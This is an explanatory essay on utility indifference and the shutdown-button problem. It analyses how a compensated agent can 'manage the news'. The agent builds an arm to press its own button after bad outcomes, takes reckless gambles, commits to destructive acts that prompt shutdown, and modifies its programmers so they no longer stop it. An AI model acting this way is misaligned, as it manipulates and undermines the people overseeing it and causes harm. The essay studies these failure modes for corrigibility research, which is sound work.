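# Managing the news: how an agent made indifferent to shutdown can profit from tying shutdown to bad outcomes

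## The shutdown button and the compensated utility function

Utility indifference is a proposal in decision theory for building an artificial agent that neither resists its own shutdown nor tries to bring it about. The designers compensate the agent, in utility, for whatever it would lose by shutting down, so that it rates stopping and carrying on as equally good. Armstrong introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* (2010) for a random event wired to a detonator. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied it to a small formal model of an agent with a shutdown button. They found that the agent can raise its expected utility, without making the world any better, by arranging for bad outcomes to coincide with a press of the button. They called this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis.

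### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure which outcome an action will lead to, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. Under the standard theory, the agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility.

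The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 60% chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should carry it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If getting soaked is 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and a dry walk without it 8, the outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

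Adding the same constant to every outcome changes no choice, and neither does adding a constant only to the rainy outcomes, provided the walker can't influence the weather. With a bonus of 10 for rain, carrying is worth 11 and leaving is worth 10, so the gap is still 1 (author's own calculation). But if the walker can make it rain, the bonus gives them a reason to do so. A shutdown button resembles weather that the agent can influence, so the amount of utility attached to a press has to be chosen carefully.

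### Seeing a value and setting it

A conditional expectation is an average over only those cases in which a stated event happens, whatever caused it. *From Dependence to Causation*, a 2016 work on causal inference, describes how an observer computes one by collecting samples, keeping those that match the condition and averaging over them.

Suppose a barometer always tracks the air pressure over 100 days (author's own figures). The pressure is high on 60 days, 6 of which are stormy, and low on the other 40, 30 of which are stormy. A picnicker values a dry day at 10 and a stormy day at 0. Of all 100 days, 64 are dry, so the average value is 6.4. Of the 60 days when the barometer reads "high", 54 are dry, so the conditional expectation is 9.

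If someone glues the needle to "high", all 100 days show a high reading, 64 of them are dry, and the average over days with a high reading drops to 6.4. Air pressure drives both the needle and the storms, so the needle carried information about the weather only while the pressure moved it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the operator do to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that do(X = x) stands for the supposition that something from outside sets X to x and cuts X off from its usual causes. Before the gluing, the probability of a storm given a high reading was 10%, while the probability given do(high reading) is 36%, the same as the overall probability of a storm.

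Intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill with its knob set to high. If someone forces the flame low without turning the knob, the gas level stays high and the meat comes out rare.

Conditional expectations also depend on which cases meet the condition, and a person can sometimes change that. Suppose a mechanic rewires the needle so that it points to "high" on dry days and drops on stormy ones. The picnicker's average over days with a high reading rises to 10, even though there are just as many storms as before.

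### The three-step model

For almost any utility function, an agent that maximises it can expect to score higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to disable its off switch or talk people out of using it. Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code does not remove that reason. Arbital's wiki article *Utility indifference* points out that an agent that can modify itself would delete such a routine if it had no use for it. The routine survives only if the agent's utility function favours shutting down after the button is pressed.

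Soares and his co-authors wanted a utility function with that property. They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and simple enough to analyse completely, though they did not expect anyone to install their button on a real machine. They used it to study what they called corrigibility, an agent's willingness to cooperate when its makers try to correct it.

The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, o, from which it learns about the button and may learn other things, such as how a gamble turned out. Press is the set of observations that count as the button having been pressed. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. For each possible a1, the agent assigns a probability to every observation. The notation puts a1 after a semicolon, as in E[U;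 a1], because a1 is an action the agent takes, not evidence it conditions on. The agent plans backwards. For each pair of a1 and o, it works out the best a2, and it then chooses the a1 with the highest expected utility, assuming it will follow with the best a2.

The model uses two utility functions. Normal utility, UN, is the programmers' attempt to write down their goals. They want a shutdown button because they may have got UN wrong. Shutdown utility, US, rewards the agent for shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues assume that somebody can specify US, but call this assumption unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machinery abruptly, but might stay active for days if it had to dismantle what it had built.

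The task is to combine UN and US into one utility function, U. The agent should shut down when the programmers press the button, build only such subagents and successors as also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue UN. The remaining two requirements are the ones at stake in managing the news:

- U must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
- U must give the agent no incentive to cause a press.

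### What goes wrong without compensation

The obvious combination sets U equal to UN if the button stays unpressed and to US if the programmers press it. The agent's behavior then depends on how many points a shutdown earns, because the agent compares scores from US with scores from UN. On its own, US expresses the same preferences whether a proper shutdown earns 1 point or 1,000, as long as failing to shut down earns less.

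Suppose the agent can do its work honestly, mislead the programmers to make them less likely to press the button, or provoke them to make them more likely to press it. Either form of manipulation reduces UN by one unit. The table gives the expected value of U for three rewards for shutting down (author's own figures).

| First action | Chance of a press | UN without a press | Shutdown earns 0 | Shutdown earns 20 | Shutdown earns 10 |
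|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.3 | 10 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Mislead the programmers | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Provoke the programmers | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

The agent gives up a unit of UN to prevent a button press if the reward for shutdown is 0, and to cause one if the reward is 20. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any action that gives up some UN and lowers the chance of a press, a low enough reward makes the agent prefer that action, and a high enough reward does the same for any action that gives up some UN and raises the chance. They regard an excessive reward as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

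A reward of 10, equal to the most UN the agent could get without a press, removes both incentives to manipulate people here. With the figures in the table, honest work is the agent's best option for any reward between 5.5 and about 10.2. But as Soares and colleagues note, the margin shrinks when manipulation lowers UN by less. If misleading or provoking people lowers it by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range runs only from 9.55 to about 10.02 (author's own calculation).

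A fixed reward also requires the designers to know in advance how much UN the agent will be able to attain, and that amount can change while the agent runs. Suppose an unexpected gain raises the value of honest work from 10 to 100 and that of each manipulation to 99, while the reward for shutdown stays at 10. Honest work then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, while misleading the programmers has an expected value of 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10 = 90.1, so the agent resists shutdown again (author's own calculation). A large loss would instead push the agent towards seeking a button press as an escape.

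### The compensated utility function

The remedy is to let the reward move with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues define

U(a1, o, a2) = UN(a1, o, a2), if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = US(a1, o, a2) + f(a1), if o is in Press

where f(a1) is the compensation:

f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1]

The compensation has two parts. The agent receives the normal utility it would expect if the button stayed unpressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. It also gives up the shutdown utility it expects after a press, which is meant to remove its reason to cause one. With a longer sequence of actions and observations, the designers would need such a correction for every partial history, but the three-step setup needs only one for each first action a1.

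The compensation f(a1) is well defined, although its definition looks circular because the expectation of US depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. Since f(a1) does not depend on a2, it adds the same constant to every option open to the agent when it chooses its second action, and so does not affect that choice. After a press the agent therefore picks whatever a2 maximises US, and so shuts down as intended. That behaviour determines the expectation of US, and with it f(a1).

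What the agent does before it knows about the button follows in a few lines. Write p for the probability of a press given a1. Then

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[UN | no press; a1] + p × (E[US | press; a1] + f(a1))

Substituting the definition of f(a1), the two US terms cancel inside the second bracket and leave E[UN | no press; a1]. So

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[UN | no press; a1] + p × E[UN | no press; a1] = E[UN | no press; a1]

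When the agent chooses a1, it now maximises only E[UN | no press; a1], so the probability of a press no longer affects its choice. In the example with three actions, honest work now scores 10 and each manipulation 9, whatever shutting down earns under US. After the windfall the scores are 100 and 99. The agent will not give up any normal utility merely to make a press more or less likely.

The algebra works only if a press and no press are both possible. If some action made a press certain, there would be no cases without a press to average over, and f(a1) would be undefined. Armstrong warned of the same problem in his version, where an agent already sure of the random event's outcome could end up dividing zero by zero.

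Expected US also cancels out of the agent's choices. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write control software for heavy construction machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when the shutdown button is pressed. US may penalise it severely for failing to do so, but any fall in expected US raises the compensation by the same amount, so the agent will not give up any expected UN to make the machines obey. The formula therefore fails the requirement about subagents outright. Soares and colleagues thought this problem was harder to fix than managing the news, because it comes from the balancing itself.

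They say that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a UN-maximiser would if it believed the button would not be pressed. *Human Control* (2023), which later restates the scheme with a normal reward and a shutdown reward, similarly says that the agent in effect assumes that no shutdown instruction can occur.

Because the probability of a press has dropped out of the calculation, the agent gains nothing from an action that changes only that probability. It can still have a reason to cause or prevent a press, because E[UN | no press; a1] is an average over the cases where the button goes unpressed, and a1 can affect which cases those are, much as the mechanic's wiring affected which days had a high reading. If a1 makes the button get pressed in the bad cases, the average over the remaining cases rises. Soares and colleagues constructed such an action using a coin and a small mechanical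 arm.

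## The coin toss and the button-pressing arm

In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent makes one observation, which shows both whether the button is pressed and how a coin landed. There are four possible observations, and Press consists of the two in which the button is pressed. UN is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, regardless of what the agent does or whether the button is pressed. Shutting down therefore doesn't lower UN, and the agent can't influence the coin.

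For its first action, the agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin comes up tails.

### Scoring the two actions

The indifferent agent ranks its first actions by E[UN | no press; a1]. For each action, it needs to know how common heads is among the cases without a press:

p(heads | no press; a1) = p(heads and no press; a1) / [p(heads and no press; a1) + p(tails and no press; a1)]

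If the agent only watches, the coin has nothing to do with the button. Heads and tails are equally common among the cases without a press, so

E[U; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the agent builds the arm, every tails leads to a press. The cases without a press are then all heads, so

E[U; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm.

The coin still lands heads half the time. The table shows the results of 100 tosses if the programmers also press the button in a random fifth of cases, for reasons of their own (author's figures). Soares and colleagues leave out such presses once the arm is in place, but including them changes neither score.

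| Result | UN | Tosses if the agent watches | Tosses if it builds the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Heads, press | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tails, no press | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tails, press | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Heads comes up 50 times in both columns, and the average UN over all 100 tosses is 5 in both. The average over the tosses without a press is 400/80 = 5 if the agent watches and 400/40 = 10 if it builds the arm. The agent knows all this, including that the arm doesn't affect the coin, but it builds the arm anyway because of how its utility function adds up the results.

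The extra points come from the compensation. Suppose shutting down always earns 1 under US. The compensation is then 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent watches and 10 − 1 = 9 if it builds the arm, so its total after a press is 5 or 10, respectively. If it watches, the agent collects 400 points from the 80 tosses without a press and 100 from the 20 with one. If it builds the arm, it still collects 400 from tosses without a press, but 600 from the 60 presses (author's own calculation). The agent earns 500 more points with the arm without getting anything more from the coin.

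The agent would build the arm even if doing so used up resources worth 4 under UN. Heads would then be worth 6 and tails −4, so the arm would score 6. That is still more than watching scores, although the average UN over all tosses falls from 5 to 1. The arm doesn't have to work reliably either. Suppose that building it uses no resources, that it presses the button after only half of the tails, and that nobody else presses it. Out of 100 tosses, 50 heads and 25 tails then remain without a press, and the score is 500/75, or about 6.7 (author's own calculations).

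This is consistent with the earlier result that the agent won't give up any UN merely to change the probability of a press. That result concerns actions that leave E[UN | no press; a1] no higher than before, whereas the arm raises it from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues had warned that many manipulative actions might not require giving up any UN, and the arm is an example.

### How this differs from wanting to shut down

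The indifferent agent gains from the arm only because the presses coincide with tails. Once the arm is in place, the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it doesn't want a press for its own sake, unlike an agent with too large a fixed reward.

The table compares four devices that could press the button after the toss. Its last column gives the scores of an agent that has no compensation and receives a fixed 20 for shutting down (author's own calculation).

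| Device | Chance of a press | Indifferent agent | Agent with a fixed reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random, 1 time in 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Presses at random, 9 times in 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 18.5 |
| Presses on tails | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Presses on heads | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

The agent with the fixed reward does best with the device that presses most often. The indifferent agent gets the same score from a random device no matter how often the device presses. This agent most prefers the device that presses on tails and least prefers the one that presses on heads, though both press equally often.

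The agent with the fixed reward of 20 would welcome a press at any time, even after seeing the coin, but the indifferent agent has to arrange for a press before the toss. If it already knew that the coin had landed tails, and its compensation took that into account, it would expect 0 with or without a press, so it would have no reason to press the button. Soares and colleagues say the agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news kept the bad news from happening. This reminds them of evidential decision theory, which judges actions by the news they bring.

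U gives the agent a reason to build the arm, so it fails the requirement that it create no incentive to cause a press. It still meets the requirement that the agent shut down after a press, because the agent stops when the coin lands tails and the arm hits the button. The agent also pursues UN the rest of the time, as required, but in a way that Soares and colleagues call undesirable. An ordinary UN-maximiser would rate the arm and watching equally at 5, and would give up nothing to get the arm.

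### Rare outcomes and wild gambles

The agent can gain much more than 5 points this way. Suppose its preferred outcome is worth V and has probability q, and every other outcome is worth 0. The agent scores qV if it watches and V if it has an arm press the button in all the other cases. The gain is (1 − q)V, which is larger for better and rarer outcomes. With the coin, the gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the good outcome is worth 1,000 and has a probability of one in 1,000, the agent scores 1 by watching and 1,000 by using the arm (author's own calculation).

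A similar calculation shows which outcomes the agent would want to pair with a press when there are more than two. Let m be the current average UN over the cases without a press. Suppose the agent arranges for a press in a fraction s of those cases, and that UN averages x in that fraction. The average over the cases that remain changes by

s(m − x)/(1 − s)

The change is positive whenever x is below m. For the coin toss, m is 5, s is 0.5 and x is 0, so the gain is again 5 (author's own derivation).

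Each time the agent removes a below-average case, the average rises, and some cases that used to be above average may now be below it. For example, if UN equals the number a die shows (author's own example), watching scores 3.5. An arm that presses on a 1 raises the score to 4, and one that presses on 1, 2 or 3 raises it to 5. A 4, which started above average, is now below it, so the agent would add it too. It would end up with an arm that presses on everything except a 6, giving a score of 6. It can't add the 6, because if a press were certain there would be no cases left to average.

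Soares and colleagues conclude that such an agent might take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown in all but the best of outcomes. Suppose it can choose between a certain 50 and a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of 60 and a loss of 10,000 otherwise (author's own figures). The true expected UN of the gamble is about −9,999.99. With an arm that presses the button after every loss, the gamble scores 60, so the agent turns down the certain 50. It would make the same choice if the loss were a million, because the agent's average leaves out the cases where it loses.

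### Presses that follow good news

A press that follows good news lowers the agent's score, since x is then above m. Suppose someone has installed an arm that presses the button on heads. All the cases without a press are then tails, and the agent's score is 0. If the agent removes the arm and watches the toss, its score returns to 5. U therefore gives the agent an incentive to prevent a press, which the compensation was also supposed to rule out.

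Removing a mechanical arm is harmless enough, but Soares and colleagues point out that the agent might realise that the programmers would try to shut it down after it received news it considers very good according to UN. It would then have an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer reacted that way.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent will find a way to achieve a UN of 100, and that its work is otherwise worth 10 (author's own figures). If it did find a way, the programmers would be horrified and would press the button. As long as they would react this way, the agent scores 10, because the cases without a press contain only ordinary work. If it could change the programmers so that they no longer minded, its score would rise to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so it would give up almost 9 units of UN to change them.

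If an outcome that UN rates very highly horrifies the programmers, they have good reason to think that they got UN wrong, which is what the button is for. The agent has an incentive to prevent them from pressing it in that case. It has no incentive to prevent a shutdown after results that are poor by the standards of UN, because those presses raise its score, and it would benefit if the programmers were stricter. So the agent tolerates correction only when the outcome is also bad according to UN.

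### Commitments to do damage

Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent with no access to its own button might commit itself in advance to destructive acts whenever it experiences something suboptimal, so that humans would press the button in those cases. They compare this with the arm, which they describe as pressing the button "in the unlucky case that the coin comes up heads". They must mean tails, since heads is worth 10.

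An agent with too large a fixed reward would have a reason to provoke a button press no matter how things were going, but the indifferent agent would do harm only after bad luck. That could make its commitment hard to detect, because an agent that has good luck never has to carry it out.

The damage can leave the agent's own score unaffected, even if it is bad according to UN. Suppose the agent commits itself, before the toss, to wrecking a building if the coin lands tails, and the wreck counts as a loss of 50 under UN (author's own figures). If humans are sure to respond by pressing the button, the wreck occurs only in cases with a press, so it never enters the average that the agent uses as its score. The commitment scores 10, compared with 5 for watching, but its average UN over all tosses is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20.

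The loss does count if humans sometimes fail to press the button. If they press it after 90% of the wrecks, then 100 tosses produce 50 heads and 5 wrecks without a press. The score is (50 × 10 − 5 × 50)/55, or about 4.5, and the agent prefers to watch. If they press it after 95% of the wrecks, the score is about 7.1 and the agent makes the commitment (author's own calculation). The agent therefore has a reason to choose acts so alarming that humans will almost certainly press the button.

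### The lottery comment of 2010

The problem had come up five years earlier, in the comments on Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* (2010). A commenter considered what an agent made indifferent to its own death would do with a lottery ticket. Playing the lottery has a 99% chance of yielding a utility of −1 and a 1% chance of yielding 99. Its expected utility is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as not playing.

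The commenter then supposed that the agent plays the lottery and commits to destroying itself if it loses. It survives only if it wins, so its average utility over the worlds in which it survives is 99. Indifference assigns the same average to the worlds in which it dies, so the plan scores 99 overall. The lottery corresponds to the coin toss, and self-destruction corresponds to the button press.

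The commenter noticed that the agent would have no reason to go through with the plan after losing. It would have to bind itself beforehand, either by rewriting itself to remove the indifference or by doing something that would make humans kill it unless it acquired a lot of resources. The second option is close to the destructive commitments that Soares and colleagues later described.

Early commenters denied that indifference worked this way. One argued that an agent that destroys itself after losing gets the utility of having lost and survived, not the utility of having won. On that reading the plan scores 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, and the commitment gains nothing (author's own calculation). The disagreement was over whether the value of dying depends on all the worlds in which the agent survives or only on those in which the lottery turned out the same way.

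The commenter then gave a more careful version, in which the agent arranges not to know the lottery result. At midnight it will learn whether anyone tried to kill it that day, and it is indifferent to this news. Beforehand, it builds a second agent and has it enter a lottery with a draw at 11 p.m. The second agent tries to kill the first if the ticket loses, and sends it the winnings at 1 a.m. if the ticket wins. The first agent then stops observing the world until midnight, so it groups all the possible lottery results together. In most of the worlds in that group where nobody tried to kill it, the ticket won, so the agent gives an attempt on its life the value of a win.

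Armstrong answered that his formal proposal did not allow this. In his 2010 report, X, the random event wired to the detonator, is something like a quantum measurement. The explosives go off if X = 1, which is nearly certain, and the agent survives if X = 0. He groups all worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, he shifts the utilities of the worlds with X = 1 so that their average equals the average for the worlds with X = 0.

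After losing the lottery, the agent can at most activate the detonator. By then it has lost in every world that shares its history, whether X comes out 1 or 0, so its compensation for being blown up is the value of surviving after a loss. The worlds in which it won have different histories, and the agent can't bring them into the comparison by not looking at the result, because worlds are grouped by what happened rather than by what the agent observed.

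Armstrong thought this kind of indifference could break only if someone manipulated the probabilities of quantum events or offered the agent a reward to stop being indifferent. The commenter accepted his answer and explained that part of the confusion came from assuming that the groups depended on the observations the agent could make.

Another participant in the discussion suggested getting the same effect by changing the agent's beliefs so that it gave X = 1 a probability of zero. The reply was that this would work but would make the agent believe impossible things, and that if X came out 1, the agent would know an "impossible" event had happened. The participant had proposed the alternative to understand what Armstrong's agent would do, and had realised that it would act as if X were certain to come out 0. A further reply confirmed this but left open what bets such an agent would accept.

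Armstrong's answer relied on a separate event X that comes after the lottery. The formula in *Corrigibility* has no such event, and it calculates the compensation from all the cases without a press, whatever happened in them. If the agent can build an arm that presses the button when its ticket loses, it wins in every case without a press. The formula then gives the plan a value of 99, as the commenter had calculated (author's own application).

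## Why conditioning on "no press" rewards the arm

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute about how to calculate expected utility. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory* (first published in 1981), wrote that evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that its followers choose acts for the good news those acts bring, even about matters they can't control. Soares and colleagues called their agent's behaviour "reminiscent" of that theory. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might work better than conditional reasoning, and left the details to future work. But their model uses conditional reasoning in two places, and replacing it in the place Lewis criticised doesn't stop the agent from building the arm.

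### Newcomb's problem

Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) presents the standard case as a game show. Door 1 has either $1,000,000 or nothing behind it, and door 2 has $10,000. The contestant can open door 1 alone or both doors, and keeps whatever is behind the doors they open. Before filming, the producers had bots study the contestant's social media accounts and predict the choice. They put the million behind door 1 only if the bots predicted that the contestant would leave door 2 shut. Whichever choice the contestant makes, there is a 51% chance that the bots predicted it.

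A follower of evidential decision theory values each option using the probabilities that hold given that they choose it:

- Door 1 only: 0.51 × 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 0 = 510,000
- Both doors: 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000

They open one door and leave $10,000 behind. A causal decision theorist reasons that the million is either already there or not, so opening both doors gets them $10,000 more in either case.

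Gallow locates the difference by dividing the facts into K, which the act can't causally affect, and C, which it can. On the evidential theory, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ p(K | A) × p(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

where Σ means adding up over every combination of K and C, and u is the utility of the result. Causal decision theory puts p(K) in place of p(K | A) and changes nothing else. In the game show, K is whether the million is behind the door. Opening only door 1 is evidence that the million is there, but it doesn't put it there.

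Gallow agrees with Lewis that the evidential policy is irrational, but thinks that causal decision theory ignores too much news. In one of his cases, a traveller has to go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the traveller would choose. As the traveller becomes more confident of going to Aleppo, it becomes more likely that Death is there, so the causal theory's recommendation can change while the traveller is deciding. Gallow proposes that agents should consider news about how much an act would improve matters, and ignore news about how good matters already were.

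### A case without a predictor

Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers understood Newcomb problems very well and still disagreed with him about the right choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with his charge but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Leaving the smaller prize isn't obviously foolish, since people who leave it tend to end up rich. Followers of functional decision theory also leave it, and they aren't managing the news. They ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different output, and a good predictor's forecast depends on that procedure.

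Isaacs and Levinstein therefore built their own case. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. John then goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. After heads, the light is green 90% of the time and red 10% of the time. After tails, the odds are reversed. Whenever he sees red, John can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

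He now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his chance of being tortured is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the light himself, so it is weaker evidence about how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his chance of being tortured is then about 86.7%, using a version in which the two lights differ in brightness. (Without that difference, the result would depend on a disputed view about how to treat experiences that feel identical.) A follower of evidential decision theory therefore pays the dollar, although paying can't change how the coin landed.

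Paying lowers the figure by adding red lights to the count, without sparing anyone. Suppose 1,000 prisoners never pay and another 1,000 always do, and the kidnappers torture 500 in each group. The prisoners who never pay see 1,000 red lights between them, and 900 of these flash in front of someone who will be tortured. Those who always pay see 1,090, and 945 of these flash in front of someone who will be tortured, so the proportion falls from 0.9 to 945/1,090, or about 0.867 (author's own calculation).

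Some defenders of evidential decision theory answer Newcomb's problem by pointing out that agents can notice their own leanings before they choose. Once an agent has taken those leanings into account, the choice itself may provide no further evidence about the prediction. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this can't help John, because what matters in his case is whether he actually pays.

Like John's dollar, the arm changes which cases go into an average but does not affect the coin. John would keep his dollar if he switched to causal decision theory, so one would naturally expect the same switch to stop the indifferent agent.

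### Conditioning on the act and conditioning on "no press"

To compare its first actions, the indifferent agent needs the probability of each observation given each action. Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree about those probabilities. The agent also needs the compensation, which contains E[UN | no press; a1]. The condition "no press" is part of the utility function, so the agent has to condition on it whichever decision theory it follows.

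Suppose the agent in the coin example follows causal decision theory. As before, shutdown earns 1 under US, the programmers press the button in a random fifth of cases, and the agent's total after a press is 5 if it watches and 10 if it builds the arm. The agent can't influence the coin, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both actions. The table shows the expected value of U for each way the coin can land (author's own calculation).

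| First action | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 | 10 | 10 |

Building the arm is better by 1 if the coin lands heads and by 9 if it lands tails. The argument for opening both doors in the game show was that it pays more wherever the money is, and the same reasoning favours building the arm. Evidential decision theory gives the same scores, because building the arm is no evidence about how the coin will land. Functional decision theory should too, since the coin doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure (author's own inference). Gallow's proposal doesn't help either, because the arm really improves matters by the standard of U.

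In Newcomb's problem, the contestant's choice is correlated with the money only because of an earlier prediction, whereas in the coin example the agent causes the correlation between presses and tails by building the arm. A causal decision theorist has no reason to ignore this, and every belief the agent relies on is true. After a press, the agent will get 9 in compensation because it built the arm.

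The decision rule matters in other situations. If an indifferent agent plays the game show while somebody presses its button at random, the presses carry no information about the money, so the compensation has no effect on its choice. The agent opens one door if it follows evidential decision theory and both if it follows causal decision theory (author's own example). The designers can therefore change the agent's decision theory without changing the condition in its compensation, and vice versa.

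Soares and colleagues' comparison fits the compensation itself. If "no press" replaces the act in the evidential formula, with the coin as K, the arm gets its score of 10. If the formula uses the unconditional probability of heads, as the causal formula does, the arm gets 5. An unpressed button is good news about the coin, but leaving the button unpressed doesn't make the coin land heads. The compensation treats the news as if it were an effect, much as Lewis said evidential decision theory does. Here, though, the designers made the mistake when they wrote the utility function, and the agent maximises that function competently.

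Counterfactual reasoning could help only inside the utility function. Suppose the designers calculate the compensation from the average UN over all tosses, which is 5 for both actions. The agent's total after any press is then 5. Using the arm scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, which is less than 10 but more than the 5 for watching, because after tails the agent receives the value of an average toss. If the designers instead score each action by E[UN | do(no press); a1], where an intervention sets the button signal to "no press", both actions score 5 (author's own calculations).

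Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested another condition, which he called very naive. Under it, the reward for shutting down is whatever the system expects to receive once the button has been pressed. With the arm in place, 60 of 100 tosses end in a press, and 10 of those are heads, so the reward averages 100/60, or about 1.7. Those 60 rewards total 100 points, and the other tosses add 400, so the arm scores 5 per toss and the agent gains nothing by building it (author's own calculation). But Carey found that the system may still have an incentive to bypass the button or to turn itself into a system without one. He suggested instead giving the system what it would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown, which is close to the condition in *Corrigibility* that rewards the arm.

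### A guarantee that depends on the human staying vigilant

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt define the compensation in the same way as Soares and colleagues. (The last line of their algorithm adds it to the normal reward after a shutdown request. They must mean the shutdown reward, since the terms wouldn't cancel otherwise.)

They also prove a guarantee for agents of this kind. It uses a notion of vigilance. A human is vigilant if they ask for a shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility for them than shutting it down. Unnecessary requests don't count against them. The guarantee makes four assumptions:

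- Every first step that maximises E[UN | no press; a1] leaves the human vigilant.
- After every such step, the agent still has a way to obey a request.
- Whatever the agent does, a request and no request both remain possible.
- Whatever the agent does, shutting it down gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

If these hold, and the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, the indifferent agent keeps the human vigilant and shuts down whenever a request arrives. Carey and Everitt assume that an agent which maximises this conditional expectation won't undermine the human's judgement. They describe this link between indifference and vigilance as a bridging assumption and don't derive it from the compensation.

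An agent that manages the news can satisfy all four assumptions. In the coin example, suppose the arm's presses count as requests and the human's utility equals UN. Shutting down then does the human no harm, so no request is ever necessary, and the human is vigilant no matter what the arm does. The other three assumptions also hold as long as the programmers sometimes press the button at random. So the guarantee applies to an agent that builds the arm, even if the arm uses up resources worth 4. The human's average utility then falls from 5 to 1, but the policy still counts as beneficial because Carey and Everitt require only that the human's expected utility be at least 0 (author's own application).

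The agent that commits itself to wrecking a building after tails breaks the assumption that shutdown is always worth at least 0. Its human is vigilant and presses the button after every wreck, but shutting the agent down can't undo the damage, so the average remains −20.

The assumption about vigilance fails when the agent benefits from preventing a press. In the earlier example, the agent changes its programmers so that an outcome worth 100 under UN no longer horrifies them. Suppose that outcome is worth −50 to the programmers and a shutdown is worth 0 (author's own figures). After the change, they let the agent carry on when they ought to stop it. The step that maximises E[UN | no press; a1] destroys their vigilance, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee therefore gives no protection against the more dangerous form of managing the news, and it permits the wasteful one.

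Carey and Everitt give an example in which an indifferent agent fails to keep the human vigilant. An operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. A manipulated operator may fail to ask for a shutdown they want. The indifferent agent manipulates the operator because doing so increases its normal reward, and the operator's expected utility is −1/4. This agent isn't managing the news, however, because an agent that sets the request by an intervention also manipulates the operator here, so the gain can't come from changing which cases end without a request.

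### Does indifference remove the incentive to control the button?

*Human Control* also claims that indifference methods remove the agent's "instrumental control incentive" on the shutdown instruction. This seems to contradict the coin example, in which the agent builds a machine to control the button. Carey and Everitt credit the result to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which defines the incentive with a thought experiment. An agent acts optimally, but a variable X that it might influence responds as if the agent had taken some other action, while everything else responds to what the agent actually did. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this would change its expected utility.

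Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. It can gain by changing the user's opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues prove that the incentive can arise only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision through X to its utility. Such a chain shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether it exists in a particular case depends on the numbers.

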